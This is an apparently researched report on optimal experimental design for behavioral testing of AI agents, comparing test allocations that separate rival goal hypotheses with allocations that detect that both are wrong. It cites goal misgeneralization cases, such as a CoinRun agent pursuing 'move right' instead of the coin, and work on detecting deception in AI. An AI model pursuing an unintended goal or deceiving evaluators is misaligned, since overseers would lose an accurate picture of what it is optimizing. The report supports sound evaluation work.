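# Dividing a test budget between telling rival goal hypotheses apart and finding out that all of them are wrong

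## The problem: sixty tests, two candidate goals, and the chance that both are wrong

Behavioral testing of an AI agent means putting the agent in chosen situations, recording what it does, and inferring its goals. *Position* (2026) argues for more such testing and describes the aim as policy inference, which means working back from a sequence of actions to the objectives, constraints or rules of thumb that drive it. Each test takes resources, so a tester usually has a fixed number of tests and has to decide how to use them. Optimal experimental design is the statistical theory of such decisions, and most of it grew out of laboratory and industrial experiments.

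In that theory, the tests that best tell two candidate explanations apart may be unable to show that both are wrong. This matters a good deal to anyone testing an agent. In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) wanted a single experiment both to fit a simple model as closely as possible and to give a high chance of detecting that the model is inadequate. Statisticians have since proposed several ways of dividing a budget between such aims, and the proposals disagree, sometimes by a lot.

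### One behavior, several goals

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. Its behavior on those levels fits at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall, or keep moving right.

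When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This ruled out the coin as the goal, but it didn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, because both goals predict the same run to the end. To distinguish them, the researchers ran another experiment with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent drawn to the wall should have stopped there, or gone through and come back. This one kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

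So "move right" survived, but from a short list of candidates. Langosco and colleagues grant that objectives other than the one they first proposed might explain the behavior, and someone could still suggest a goal that nobody has tested, such as reaching parts of the level that have not yet come into view. The part of the agent that estimates future reward also rated positions beside the wall highest, while the part that picks moves took the agent straight past them, so neither "wall" nor "right" describes the whole system.

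Good performance in training does not show which goal an agent has, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in a world of apples, shields and monsters, whose designers wanted it to prefer shields only while monsters were present. Agents trained on 25-step episodes could prefer shields all the time and still do well. The two preferences led to different behavior in longer runs, after the agent had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered monster-free situations during training, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

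Amin and Singh (2016) address the general problem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function, the numerical score it maximizes, from its behavior. In a single fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit what the agent does. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each would never change the agent's choices. Amin and Singh call the rest experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a small grid always takes a shortest path to one particular square. It may value only that square, or it may also place a smaller value on a second square that lies on one of the shortest paths. A tester could not tell these explanations apart by watching the agent in the same grid, however long they watched, but could do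 so immediately by moving the walls.

Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can build any environment can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from those harmless changes of scale, and that the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But they assume that the agent behaves optimally for some reward function over the states the tester has listed. Under that assumption, the true reward function is always in the set that the experiments narrow down. A tester with two hypotheses about an agent has no guarantee that either is right, so evidence against one supports the other only as far as the tester has reason to believe that one of them is.

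*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that attributing goals to language models is much harder than attributing them to animals. For animals, an observer starts from a decent list, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With a language model, observers are often unsure of its goals and its beliefs at the same time. Many attributions may then predict the same behavior, and there may be no fact about which of them the system really has. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gave language-model agents predetermined profiles and found that different motivations generally leave statistically separable traces in behavior. That is encouraging for telling known motives apart, but experiments that assign the motive in advance don't help much when the real motive may be one the experimenter hasn't thought to look for.

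Some of the remaining ambiguity is not worth a test. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically fit the data even when the data is unlimited, and that this is often acceptable because they all lead to the same outcome in the intended application. The problem is an agent that does something none of the candidate goals predicts, in a situation nobody tested.

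### An invented agent and its marker

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent has learned to cross a room to a spot where a box stands beside a glowing marker, and a tester wants to know which of the two attracts it. The marker's brightness, x, ranges from −1 (dimmest) to +1 (brightest) across tests. In each test, the tester scores the agent's effort toward the marker, y. Scores at the same brightness vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The budget is 60 tests.

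Under the "box" hypothesis, the agent wants the box, so its average effort y is the same at every brightness x, and y = b0. Under the "marker" hypothesis, average effort changes steadily with brightness, so y = b0 + b1x. The tester estimates b0 and b1 by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the observed scores and the model's predictions.

Both hypotheses may be wrong. Effort might peak at an intermediate brightness, perhaps the one the agent saw most in training, and fall off on either side, which adds a curve (a term in x²). Or the agent might hardly react to moderate changes but react strongly to extreme ones, which adds an S-shape (a term in x³). Each of these patterns is a shared misfit, meaning that neither hypothesis can reproduce it with any parameter values.

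The box model is the marker model with b1 set to zero, so statisticians would call the two models nested. If a sloping line cannot fit the data, a flat line cannot either, so one check of the straight-line fit covers both hypotheses. Many real rivals are not nested. If "box" had said that effort changes steadily with distance from the door, while "marker" still said that it changes steadily with brightness, neither model would contain the other. The tester would then have to check each separately, and would have found a shared misfit only if both failed.

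### Telling "box" from "marker"

In statistics, a design is a list of test situations and the share of the budget each receives. For example, a design might put half the tests at −1 and half at +1, which with 60 tests means 30 at each end. Using shares makes designs easy to compare regardless of budget size, though a share must be rounded when it does not come to a whole number of tests.

Suppose that "marker" is true and that the slope b1 is 0.4. The best the box model can do is a constant equal to the average effort over the tests. It then misses the true line, at each brightness, by 0.4 times the distance between that brightness and the average brightness tested. Square these misses, average them over the tests, multiply by the number of tests and divide by the noise variance (here 1). The result is the noncentrality: the squared size of a real departure, as this particular design sees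 it, relative to noise. Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, use the same quantity without the last two steps, which do not affect the ranking of designs. For linear models like these, they note, the design with the largest noncentrality also gives the standard test between the two models its highest power, meaning the best chance of noticing that the simpler model is wrong. (Choosing a design in this way is the T-criterion.)

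With 30 tests at each end, the average brightness is 0 and every test is at distance 1 from it, so every miss is 0.4 and the noncentrality is 60 × 0.16 = 9.6. With 20 tests each at −1, 0 and +1, the middle 20 contribute nothing because a flat line and a sloping line agree there, and the noncentrality drops to 40 × 0.16 = 6.4. If the tester instead divides the range into sixty equal slices and runs one test in the middle of each, the average squared distance is about a third and the noncentrality is about 3.2. A tester who knows the noise level and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms has roughly an 87%, 72% and 43% chance of detecting the slope in the three cases respectively.

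No design does better than putting half the tests at each end. The square of a brightness between −1 and +1 is at most 1, and equals 1 only at the ends, so the average squared distance is largest when the tests are split equally between the two ends. *Optimal Designs Which Are Efficient for Lack of Fit Tests* (Bischoff and Miller, 2006) gives the same split as the best design for estimating a slope when no tests are reserved for checking the model.

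A design's efficiency is its score on some criterion divided by the best score any design can reach. For separating "box" from "marker", the three-brightness design has an efficiency of 67% and the even spread about 33%. Since noncentrality grows in proportion to the number of tests, a tester using the even spread would need about three times as many tests to do as well as with the two ends.

The loss of efficiency from covering the whole range may be acceptable in the marker example, but it can be much larger in other cases, so spreading the tests out is not a safe default. Atkinson and Bogacka compared designs for telling apart two models of how a drug slows an enzyme. A grid of 121 combinations of concentrations, typical of those used in that field, was between 1.1% and 3.4% efficient for choosing between the models, depending on how far the truth lay from the simpler one. An experimenter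 using the grid would need roughly 30 to 90 times as many measurements as with the best design, because the informative concentrations occupied a small corner of the range and nearly all of the grid lay outside it.

### Why thirty and thirty can show no misfit

A lack-of-fit test is the usual way to find out whether a model has missed something. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, describes it as a comparison of two estimates of the noise. The first, called pure error, is the scatter among repeated scores from the same test situation. Those scores differ only through noise, so this estimate doesn't depend on any model. The second comes from the gaps between the average score in each situation and the fitted model's prediction there. If the model is right, both estimate the same noise, and the ratio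 of their squares is near 1. If the model has missed a real pattern, the second estimate is too large, which raises the ratio. The tester rejects the model when the ratio passes a cut-off that a correct model would exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

The tester computes the second estimate by adding up the squared gaps, each weighted by its number of repeats, and dividing the sum by the number of distinct situations minus the number of parameters in the model. A straight line has two parameters, so with three brightness levels the divisor is 3 − 2 = 1. With two levels the divisor is zero, so the test can't be done.

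When all 60 tests are at −1 and +1, they give only two averages. A straight line can pass through any two points, so least squares fits both averages exactly, whatever the agent does between those two points.

Suppose an agent's true average effort is 3 − x², so that it tries hardest in a room of middling brightness. Its average effort is 3 there and 2 at both extremes, a difference of one standard deviation. A tester who runs 30 tests at each extreme will miss this difference and usually conclude that brightness does not matter and that "box" is right. If the true average is instead 3 + 0.4x − x², the averages at the extremes are 1.6 and 2.4. The tester will then most likely report "marker", with a slope of about 0.4, and again miss the curve.

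An S-shaped relationship can mislead the tester more. If the truth is 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³, the averages at the ends are again 1.6 and 2.4, because x³ and x take the same values at −1 and +1. The tester reports that effort rises with brightness, but it falls between about −0.41 and +0.41, some 40% of the range. Ten thousand more tests at the two ends would make the estimated slope more precise without revealing that it is wrong. Bischoff and Miller make this point generally for the classical optimal designs for polynomials, under which departures from the assumed model "are not detectable".

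Moving 20 of the tests to the middle makes it possible to detect the curve, which the two-ends design could not test for. If the truth is 3 + 0.4x − x², the three averages are 1.6, 3.0 and 2.4, apart from noise. The least-squares line still has a slope of 0.4, but it passes through 2.33 at the center, so it misses the averages by a third at each end and by two thirds in the middle. The average squared miss is 2/9, and multiplying it by 60 gives a noncentrality of 13.3 for the truth's departure from the straight line. The chance of detecting the curve is then about 95%, but the chance of detecting the slope drops from 87% to 72%.

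Most testers would probably accept that trade, at least for a curve of this size. But the 20 tests in the middle can't detect the S-shape, because x³ and x also agree at 0. Detecting it requires tests at other brightnesses, such as −½ and +½, and those have to come out of the same sixty. How many tests are worth moving depends on which misfits the tester considers plausible, how large they might be, and how much power to separate "box" from "marker" the tester is willing to give up. Statisticians' proposals since 1959 rest on different answers to these questions. For each proposal, this report uses the marker example to show how many of the sixty tests go at each brightness, and why.

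## Box and Draper (1959): planning for a model that is wrong

Box and Draper assume that any simple model is wrong to some extent, and they plan the experiment around that. They say most earlier theory treated the fitted model as exactly right, so it considered only the error from noise.

Box and Draper rank their two requirements. A design must first (a) let the polynomial (a straight line in the marker example) fit closely over a "region of interest", the range of situations in which the experimenter wants good predictions. Among the designs that meet (a), the experimenter then picks one that (b) has a high chance of detecting misfit.

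They say only that it seems reasonable to treat (a) as the more important. That ranking suits their purpose, which is to help someone who doesn't know the form of the true relationship and wants a workable approximation to it, such as an industrial chemist looking for the best operating temperature. The chemist already assumes that a straight line is somewhat wrong, so getting a line close to the true relationship is more useful than confirming the error with a test. For someone testing rival goals, however, "neither goal fits" may be the most important possible result.

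### Two sources of error in one number

In the marker example, the region of interest is the full range of brightness x, from −1 to +1. The tester fits a straight line, but the agent's true average effort is t0 + t1x + qx², where q is the size of the curve. If the tests lie symmetrically around 0, the effect of the design depends on c, the average of x² over the tests. The value of c is 1 for thirty tests at each end, 2/3 for twenty each at −1, 0 and +1, and about 1/3 for an even spread.

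Noise makes the fitted line uncertain in two ways. With N tests and noise variance σ², the variance of the line's height at the center is σ²/N, and the variance of its slope is σ²/(Nc). The predicted effort at brightness x therefore has variance (σ²/N)(1 + x²/c). Over the region of interest x² averages 1/3, so the average variance, multiplied by N/σ² to remove the scale, is

V = 1 + 1/(3c).

This is the variance error. It shrinks as the tests move outward, because a wide base fixes a slope more firmly.

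The curve causes a different error. Over many repetitions of the experiment the fitted slope would average t1, which is correct, but the curve shifts the line's height by qc. At brightness x the line then misses the truth by q(c − x²). Squaring this, averaging it over the region and rescaling as before gives the bias error,

B = a²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45], where a = q√N/σ.

The quantity a is the size of the curvature relative to the noise left after N tests. The 4/45 stays whatever the tester does, because a straight line cannot fit a curve exactly. The tester can control only the other term, which is zero when c is 1/3.

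The total is J = V + B, and requirement (a) is to make J small. V is smallest when c is large and B is smallest when c is 1/3, so the best c depends on a. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives c²(c − 1/3) = 1/(6a²). If a is close to zero, c should be as large as possible, and as a grows, the best c falls toward 1/3. Since a increases with the square root of N, bias matters more when the budget is larger. More tests average out the noise but don't correct the error from fitting a line that has the wrong shape.

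Box and Draper tabulate the square root of c, the typical distance of a test from the center. The last column below converts their values to the marker example, with the remaining tests at brightness 0.

| Main source of error | a | √c | Tests at each end, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | infinite | 0.58 | 10 |
| Variance and bias equal | 4.49 | 0.62 | 12 |
| Variance four times bias | 1.82 | 0.72 | 16 |
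| Variance only | 0 | unbounded | 30 (the range stops at ±1) |

To choose a row, an experimenter needs some idea of a, which depends on a curve nobody has measured yet. Box and Draper suggest that a sensible experimenter would pick a model and a region for which variance and bias are about equal. They admit that this is "not very precise", but the best spread is not very sensitive to the ratio between the two. Even when variance is four times bias, the best spread is much nearer to the bias-only value than to the variance-only one.

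Box and Draper conclude that a planner who had to ignore either bias or noise might do better to ignore noise. By the formula for J, when a is 1.82, planning for bias alone gives a J about 12% above the minimum, while planning for noise alone, with thirty tests at each end, gives one about 51% above it. When a is 4.49, the increases are roughly 2% and 226%. Planning for noise alone gives the smaller J only when a is below about 1.2, which in the marker example means a curve of less than 0.16 standard deviations. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, there is no noise, and the bias-only row applies.

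Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that bias dominates here because of the way the line is fitted. Ordinary least squares finds the best line for the brightnesses tested, which is not the best line for the region unless the tests cover it evenly. Azriel instead draws the test situations at random and gives each score a larger weight where tests are sparse. With enough tests, the fitted line gets close to the best line for the region, and the remaining bias is negligible next to the variance. An even spread is then no longer optimal. For a straight line and fairly low noise, Azriel's design makes tests four times as dense at the ends as in the middle, which gives a c of about 0.47. The correction still needs some tests everywhere, because weighting can't make up for brightnesses that were never tested. The 4/45 also remains, because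 the weighted fit is still a straight line.

### Matching the moments of an even spread

The value 1/3 is the average of x² over the region itself, and matching the region's averages also minimizes bias in more general cases. A design's moments are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on over its tests. Box and Draper prove that when a polynomial of degree d1 is fitted by least squares and the truth is a polynomial of higher degree d2, the average squared bias is as small as possible if the design's moments up to order d1 + d2 equal those of an even spread over the region. This holds whatever the size of the missing terms.

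For a line fitted to a quadratic truth, the order is 1 + 2 = 3. The first three moments should then be 0, 1/3 and 0, as in the bias-only row of the table. If the truth might also contain an x³ term, the order rises to 4, and the average of x⁴ should be 1/5.

The theorem works because, when the true function is a polynomial, the placement of the tests affects the line that best fits them only through its moments, and the same is true of the region and its best line. If the moments match, the two lines are the same apart from noise, and the only bias left is the part that no line could remove.

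An even spread matches every moment, at least approximately, so it suits an experimenter who knows only that the true response is some polynomial. Box and Draper thought it unrealistic to assume so little knowledge. Most responses are fairly smooth, so the low-order terms matter more, and they did not think even spacing was necessarily the best choice.

The theorem also depends on what counts as the region of interest. If an agent meets mostly bright markers in use, errors at the bright end matter more than errors at the dim end. Box and Draper mention an unpublished extension by C. L. Mallows that allows some parts of the region to count more than others. Wiens (2015) notes in *Robustness of Design* that the even spread is special because of how the experimenter defines bias.

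### Requirement (b), and a warning about taking it too far

Requirement (a) settles c but leaves a choice among many designs that share it, and requirement (b) decides between them. For a symmetric design, the noncentrality of a curve is

N(q²/σ²)(m4 − c²),

where m4 is the fourth moment, the average of x⁴ over the tests. With c already fixed, the tester should make m4 large. In practice this means having some tests near the center and others far out, because a curve shows up as a difference between the two. With thirty tests at each end, m4 and c² are both 1 and the noncentrality is zero.

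Taken to its limit, the rule gives a strange design. Box and Draper show that the fourth moment is largest when all but two of the tests are at the center and the other two are at equal distances on either side. With 60 tests and a c of 0.36, 58 tests go at the center and one at each of ±3.3, more than three times as far out as the edge of the region of interest.

They call this arrangement "not particularly acceptable", because it is best only if the truth is exactly quadratic. If the truth also has an x³ term, bias is smallest when m4 is 1/5, which makes the ratio m4/c² equal to 1.8. In the design with 58 central tests, that ratio is 30. An x³ term would tilt the fitted line badly, and the tester would have almost no data from the rest of the range to detect this. Box and Draper advise against a small fourth moment, but also against one large enough to cause serious cubic bias. They leave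 the exact value to the experimenter's "relative anxiety" about the two dangers.

### Eleven, thirty-eight, eleven

Box and Draper let tests fall outside the region of interest and assume that the design never reaches the limits of the wider range where experiments are possible. In the marker example, brightness can only vary from −1 to +1, so the tester has to meet both requirements within those limits. Because x⁴ is never larger than x² in that range, m4 cannot exceed c. The two are equal only when every test is at −1, 0 or +1, so requirement (b) selects those three brightnesses.

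Suppose the truth is again 3 + 0.4x − x², with a curve one standard deviation deep. Then a = √60, or about 7.7, and the best c is about 0.36. That puts 21 or 22 tests at the ends, so the nearest symmetric design has 11 at each end and 38 in the middle.

The line predicts much better with this allocation. Its root mean squared prediction error over the range is 0.35 standard deviations with 11, 38 and 11 tests, compared with 0.47 with twenty at each of the three brightnesses and 0.75 with thirty at each end. If there turns out to be no curve, the 11/38/11 design predicts worse than testing only at the two ends. J is then 1.91 instead of 1.33, which is a 43% larger mean squared error.

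The average also doesn't show where the errors fall. With 11, 38 and 11 tests, the curve makes the line miss by 0.37 standard deviations in the middle and 0.63 at the ends. With 30 tests at each end, the line misses by one standard deviation in the middle but is right at the ends. In *A new graphical approach for comparing response surface designs*, Mukhopadhyay and Khuri (2008) found something similar when they compared standard three-variable designs with different numbers of tests at the center. The extra central tests improved predictions near the center but not near the edge.

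The 11/38/11 design is a poor choice if the tester is worried about an S-shape. Suppose the truth is 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³. The best straight line over the whole range then has a slope of 0.08, but the 11/38/11 design gives an average slope of 0.4, the same as thirty and thirty. Sixty evenly spaced brightnesses give an average slope very close to 0.08, and their bias error is less than a third of the 11/38/11 design's.

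But a design can protect the line from a misfit without revealing the misfit. A tester who knows the noise level, runs an even spread and tests specifically for an x³ term would detect the S-shape only about 15% of the time. Some designs meet requirement (a) almost perfectly, giving about the best line available, but cannot show the S-shape at all. An example is 17 tests at each of −0.775 and +0.775 with 26 at 0, which comes close to matching the first four moments of an even spread. At these three brightnesses x³ is practically equal to 0.6x, so the scores from an S-shaped response lie on a straight line.

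An even spread is also less likely to detect the simpler misfit. It has about a 64% chance of detecting the curve in 3 + 0.4x − x², compared with 96% for 11, 38 and 11. So moving toward even spacing makes sense only if the tester thinks an S-shape is fairly plausible or cares mainly about the quality of the predictions.

### Several features at once

Test situations usually differ in more features than brightness. For k features, Box and Draper scale each one so that the region of interest is a sphere of radius 1. If bias were the only error, the root mean square distance of the tests from the center should be √(k/(k + 2)), which is 0.58 for one feature, 0.71 for two and 0.89 for eight. When there is also noise, they recommend a somewhat larger distance that is still below 1.

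One of their designs covers eight features in 16 tests. Each feature takes one of two levels, and the tests are eight combinations of levels and their mirror images, with every level reversed. Including the mirror images prevents any curve, or any interaction between two features, from distorting the estimated straight-line effect of a single feature.

But all 16 tests are equally far from the center, which is the same problem as with thirty and thirty. If the agent's response curves along each feature separately, with no interactions, the 16 tests can't detect the curvature. To fix this, Box and Draper add tests at the center, where every feature is at its middle value. The difference between the average score there and the average of the other 16 reflects the sum of the curvatures along the features. Repeating the central tests also provides the estimate of pure error required for a lack-of-fit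 test.

The gap reflects only the sum of the bends, so bends in opposite directions can cancel. An agent that responds most strongly to medium brightness and least strongly to medium distance could produce the same average at the center as elsewhere. Passing this check is therefore weaker evidence for a goal hypothesis than it might seem.

### What the answer assumes

All these allocations depend on Box and Draper's assumption that the truth is a polynomial of some stated higher degree, which determines which moments matter. But an agent might behave normally except between brightness 0.3 and 0.5, where it behaves quite differently. The 11/38/11 design has no tests in that interval, and a low-degree polynomial wouldn't describe the behavior well in any case.

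The tester also cannot know the size of the departure before running the tests, and J depends on it because J contains a, and therefore q. Mukhopadhyay and Khuri avoid this problem by comparing designs on quantities that bound the prediction error without using the unknown coefficients. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, Wiens (2025) traces research on robust design largely to Box and Draper. This research includes minimax methods, which replace the assumed polynomial with a class of possible departures and plan for the worst of them.

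Draper himself later tried treating the missing terms as random. Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, suppose that the neglected coefficients have an average of zero and a variance equal to γ times the noise variance. The planner then needs only γ, not the actual curve. For a first-degree model with k features and n tests, they find the best c to be

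c = [2γn(k + 2)]^(−1/3).

They treat a value of γ as typical if the missing terms add, at most, as much variance as the noise within the region. In most such cases their tests fall somewhat inside the region of interest, which broadly agrees with the 1959 paper.

Their examples have two to eight features, and the formula gives a rather different answer for the marker. With one feature, 60 tests and γ = 1, c is 0.14, which puts about four tests at each end and 52 in the middle. On Box and Draper's J, with a curve of one standard deviation, that design scores 10.9, while a design with 11, 38 and 11 tests scores 7.3. The criteria disagree because Draper and Guttman count how much a random curve moves the fitted line, which moves least when most tests are at the center. They leave out the distance between the line and the curve, which J includes. For a tester who cares about predictions across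 the whole range, the 1959 criterion seems better.

Few experimenters had adopted any of this by 2010, when Piepel reviewed five decades of work in *Perspectives on Prediction Variance and Bias*. Most methods used in practice for evaluating designs were still based on variance alone, and few software packages offered methods that account for bias.

A more basic difficulty for a tester of rival goals is that Box and Draper were solving a different problem. They note that estimating the parameters of a known relationship and approximating an unknown one lead to different experimental designs, and they deal only with the second. J does not measure how well a design separates "box" from "marker". With 11, 38 and 11 tests, the chance of detecting a slope of 0.4 is about 47%, compared with 87% with thirty at each end. The tester would need about 164 tests in the same proportions to reach 87%.

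With 20 tests at each of the three brightnesses, a tester detects the slope 72% of the time and the curve 95% of the time. The 11/38/11 design raises the rate for the curve by only one percentage point, so moving another 18 tests from the ends to the middle barely helps the tester find out that both hypotheses are wrong. The move makes sense for someone who also wants to predict the agent's effort across the whole range with a straight line.

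## Atkinson's criteria: separating rival models while estimating them

Box and Draper left aside the problem of separating one model from another, which Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov took up in 1975. In their approach, which statisticians now call the T-criterion, the experimenter treats one of two rival models as true, with known parameter values, and lets the other fit as well as it can. The best design is the one on which the other model still misses by most. In symbols, the experimenter looks for the design with the largest value of

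T = min over θ of Σ wᵢ [η₁(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ)]².

Here wᵢ is the share of the tests at situation xᵢ, η₁(xᵢ) is the average outcome there under the model treated as true, and η₂(xᵢ, θ) is the other model's prediction when its parameters are θ. Taking the minimum over θ fits the other model as closely as possible to the first, so the criterion counts only the disagreement that no choice of parameters can remove.

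For linear models, the design with the largest T gives the F-test between two nested models the most power, because T is the test's noncentrality before scaling by the number of tests and the noise. The F-test compares how much the larger model's extra terms improve the fit with how much noise alone would improve it. Dette and Titoff (2009) show in *Optimal Discrimination Designs* that this link between T and power also holds for nonlinear models if the departure from the smaller model is small.

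### Where the wrong model misses most

Suppose the tester wants to separate "marker", a straight line, from a model with a curve, y = b0 + b1x + qx². A line can absorb b0 and b1 completely, so only the curve matters. Put a share p of the tests at brightness 0 and split the rest equally between −1 and +1. Then x² is 0 in a share p of the tests and 1 in the others, and the best line misses by an average squared amount of

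T = q²p(1 − p).

This is largest when p is one half, which gives shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or 15, 30 and 15 tests. With a curve of one standard deviation, the noncentrality is 15, and the tester detects the curve about 97% of the time. The allocation doesn't depend on the size of the curve, because q² only multiplies the result. Atkinson and Bogacka note that this is true whenever the models are linear and differ by a single parameter.

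This stops being true when the larger model has two extra parameters. Atkinson and Fedorov's example was a quadratic against a constant, which in the marker example means a curved response against "box". The T-optimal design puts half the tests where the quadratic is highest and half where it is lowest, and those places depend on its coefficients. If the truth is 3 + 0.4x − x², effort peaks at a brightness of 0.2 and is lowest at −1, so thirty tests go to each and the noncentrality is about 31. If the tester has the sign of the slope wrong and the truth is 3 − 0.4x − x², the same sixty tests give a noncentrality of about 3.5, or 11% of what the right design would give. Twenty tests at each of −1, 0 and +1 give 63% of the right design's noncentrality in either case. Statisticians call designs like the T-optimal one locally optimal, meaning optimal only if the assumed parameter values are right.

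Dette and Titoff picture a T-optimal design by first fitting the wrong model so that its largest error anywhere in the range is as small as possible. The design then tests only situations where the error reaches that size, and T equals its square. When the wrong model is a line and the true model adds an x² term, the largest error is half the curve's depth and occurs at −1, 0 and +1.

The best straight-line approximation to an x³ term is 0.75x, which misses by 1/4 at −1, −½, ½ and 1. One T-optimal design divides sixty tests among those four brightnesses as 10, 20, 20 and 10. If the truth is 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³, the S-shape from the earlier examples, this design detects it about 34% of the time, compared with 15% for an even spread. No design can do better with sixty tests. Detecting an S-shape takes many tests because a straight line can match most of it, and the tester would need 240 to reach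 87%.

Dette, Melas and Shpilev, in *T-Optimal Designs for Discrimination Between Two Polynomial Models*, simulated a similar comparison with 48 tests and a noise standard deviation of 1. The T-optimal design had 8 tests at each end and 16 at each of −½ and ½, while the equally spaced design had 12 at each of four points. With an x³ coefficient of 1.5, the F-test rejected the straight line in 64% of runs under the T-optimal design and 44% under the equally spaced one. With a coefficient of 2, the figures were 90% and 64%.

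### Checking that no added test would help

For complicated models, a computer has to search for the best design, and experimenters can use the equivalence theorem to check whether the search has finished. They fit the wrong model as closely as possible to the true model under the proposed design, then compute the squared gap between the two at every possible test situation, including those the design leaves out. The design is T-optimal if and only if the squared gap never exceeds T, the average squared gap over the tests in the design. If the squared gap exceeds T somewhere, moving some tests there will improve the design.

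For a curve of depth 1 and the 15/30/15 allocation, the gap between the curve and the fitted line is x² − ½, apart from sign. The squared gap is at most 1/4, which equals T, so the design passes. With twenty tests at each brightness, the gap in the middle is two thirds. Its square is 4/9, but T is only 2/9, so more tests should go to the middle.

Atkinson and Fedorov turned the check into an algorithm that repeatedly adds a small share of tests where the gap is largest. It converges slowly, and *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2018) reports that it fails to find the solution when there are more than five pairs of models to compare. The paper's own algorithm chooses situations in a similar way but recalculates the shares at each step, and it can handle more than 240 comparisons.

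The check covers every test situation but only the models on the list. For "box" against "marker" with a slope of 0.4, thirty tests at each end give a T of 0.16. The squared gap, 0.16x², never exceeds that value, so the design passes with no tests in the middle. A design can therefore pass the check and still be unable to show that both models are wrong.

### Adding estimation to discrimination

T-optimal designs also often can't estimate the model they are meant to support, which led Atkinson to combine T-optimality with another criterion. Dette and Titoff prove that for nested linear models these designs usually use too few distinct situations to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. In the S-shape example, a design with 20, 30 and 10 tests at −1, −½ and ½ is also T-optimal, but three averages cannot determine the four coefficients of a full cubic.

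The standard criterion for estimation is the D-criterion, under which the experimenter chooses the design that makes the joint confidence region of the parameters smallest. Efforts to serve both aims go back at least to 1968, when Hill, Hunter and Wichern proposed a joint criterion for experiments run one after another. Mikulecká (1983), in *On a Hybrid Experimental Design*, wanted one design that would inform the experimenter both about the assumed model and about the hypothesis that it is adequate. May and Tommasi (2011), in *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models*, describe a series of later proposals that average two efficiencies, at first for nested models that differ by one parameter and then for models that differ by several. Atkinson's version of 2008 measures discrimination by the T-criterion. It is called the DT-criterion, and the experimenter maximizes

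(1 − k) log(T-efficiency) + k log(D-efficiency).

The weight k runs from 0, for discrimination only, to 1, for estimation only. Using efficiencies puts the two aims on the same scale. Taking logarithms rules out any design with zero efficiency for either aim, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

How much a compromise can gain depends on how far the two aims conflict. In Atkinson and Bogacka's enzyme models, the D-optimum design divides the measurements equally among four combinations of concentrations. The best discriminating design uses four similar combinations but puts half of the measurements at one and less than a tenth at another. When the departure from the simpler model is very small, the D-optimum design has a T-efficiency of about 72%, and the discriminating design has a D-efficiency of about 78%. A design chosen for one purpose therefore wastes about a quarter of the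 measurements when used for the other. The grid of 121 combinations, which was nearly useless for choosing between the models, is little better for estimation, with a D-efficiency of 5 to 9%.

The conflict is milder when the rival models are a curve and a straight line. The D-optimum design for the curved model is 20/20/20, which has a T-efficiency of 89%, while the 15/30/15 design has a D-efficiency of 94%. With k = ½, the DT-optimum design puts 27 of the 60 tests in the middle and has a T-efficiency of 99% and a D-efficiency of 97%.

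### Why the compromise still ends up at 30/0/30

For "box" against "marker" there is nothing to compromise about. Let V be the variance of brightness over the tests, which is the average squared distance from the average brightness. T is 0.16V when the slope is 0.4. The D-criterion for the marker model's two parameters also depends only on V, and the D-efficiency is the square root of V. The DT-criterion therefore reduces to

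(1 − k/2) log V,

apart from constants. For every k from 0 to 1 the tester should make V as large as possible, and that means thirty tests at each end and none in the middle.

In this example, the estimation part adds no variety to the tests, because the D-criterion measures how precisely the data determine a model's parameters, assuming the model is right. Combining discrimination and estimation protects against choosing the wrong rival and against an imprecise estimate of the right one, but here it doesn't help the tester find out that both are wrong.

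When the rivals are not nested, tests chosen to separate them are somewhat better at showing that both are wrong. Suppose that "box" predicts a steady change with distance from the door and "marker" a steady change with brightness, with both features scaled from −1 to +1. The best design for separating them puts 15 tests at each of the four combinations of extreme values. If the agent responds to both features, with a slope of 0.4 for each, the tester will find a leftover effect of distance under "marker" and a leftover effect of brightness under "box", each about 87% of the time. The design can therefore detect a mixture of the two rivals, but it can't detect a curved response to either feature because every test is at an extreme.

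### Putting a curved model on the list

The tester can make the criterion respond to misfit by adding a third model, with a curve, and scoring the design on two comparisons, "box" against "marker" and "marker" against the curved model. The tester doesn't have to believe the curved model, because it stands in for the possibility that both hypotheses are wrong.

Let k now be the weight on detecting the curve and 1 − k the weight on detecting the slope. For a given spread, the three brightnesses −1, 0 and +1 make a curve easiest to detect, and an unequal split between the ends would help neither comparison. So only the middle share p remains to be chosen. The slope's noncentrality is proportional to 1 − p and the curve's to p(1 − p). Apart from constants, the criterion is

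(1 − k) log(1 − p) + k log[p(1 − p)] = log(1 − p) + k log p.

Setting the derivative to zero gives k/p = 1/(1 − p), and therefore

p = k/(1 + k).

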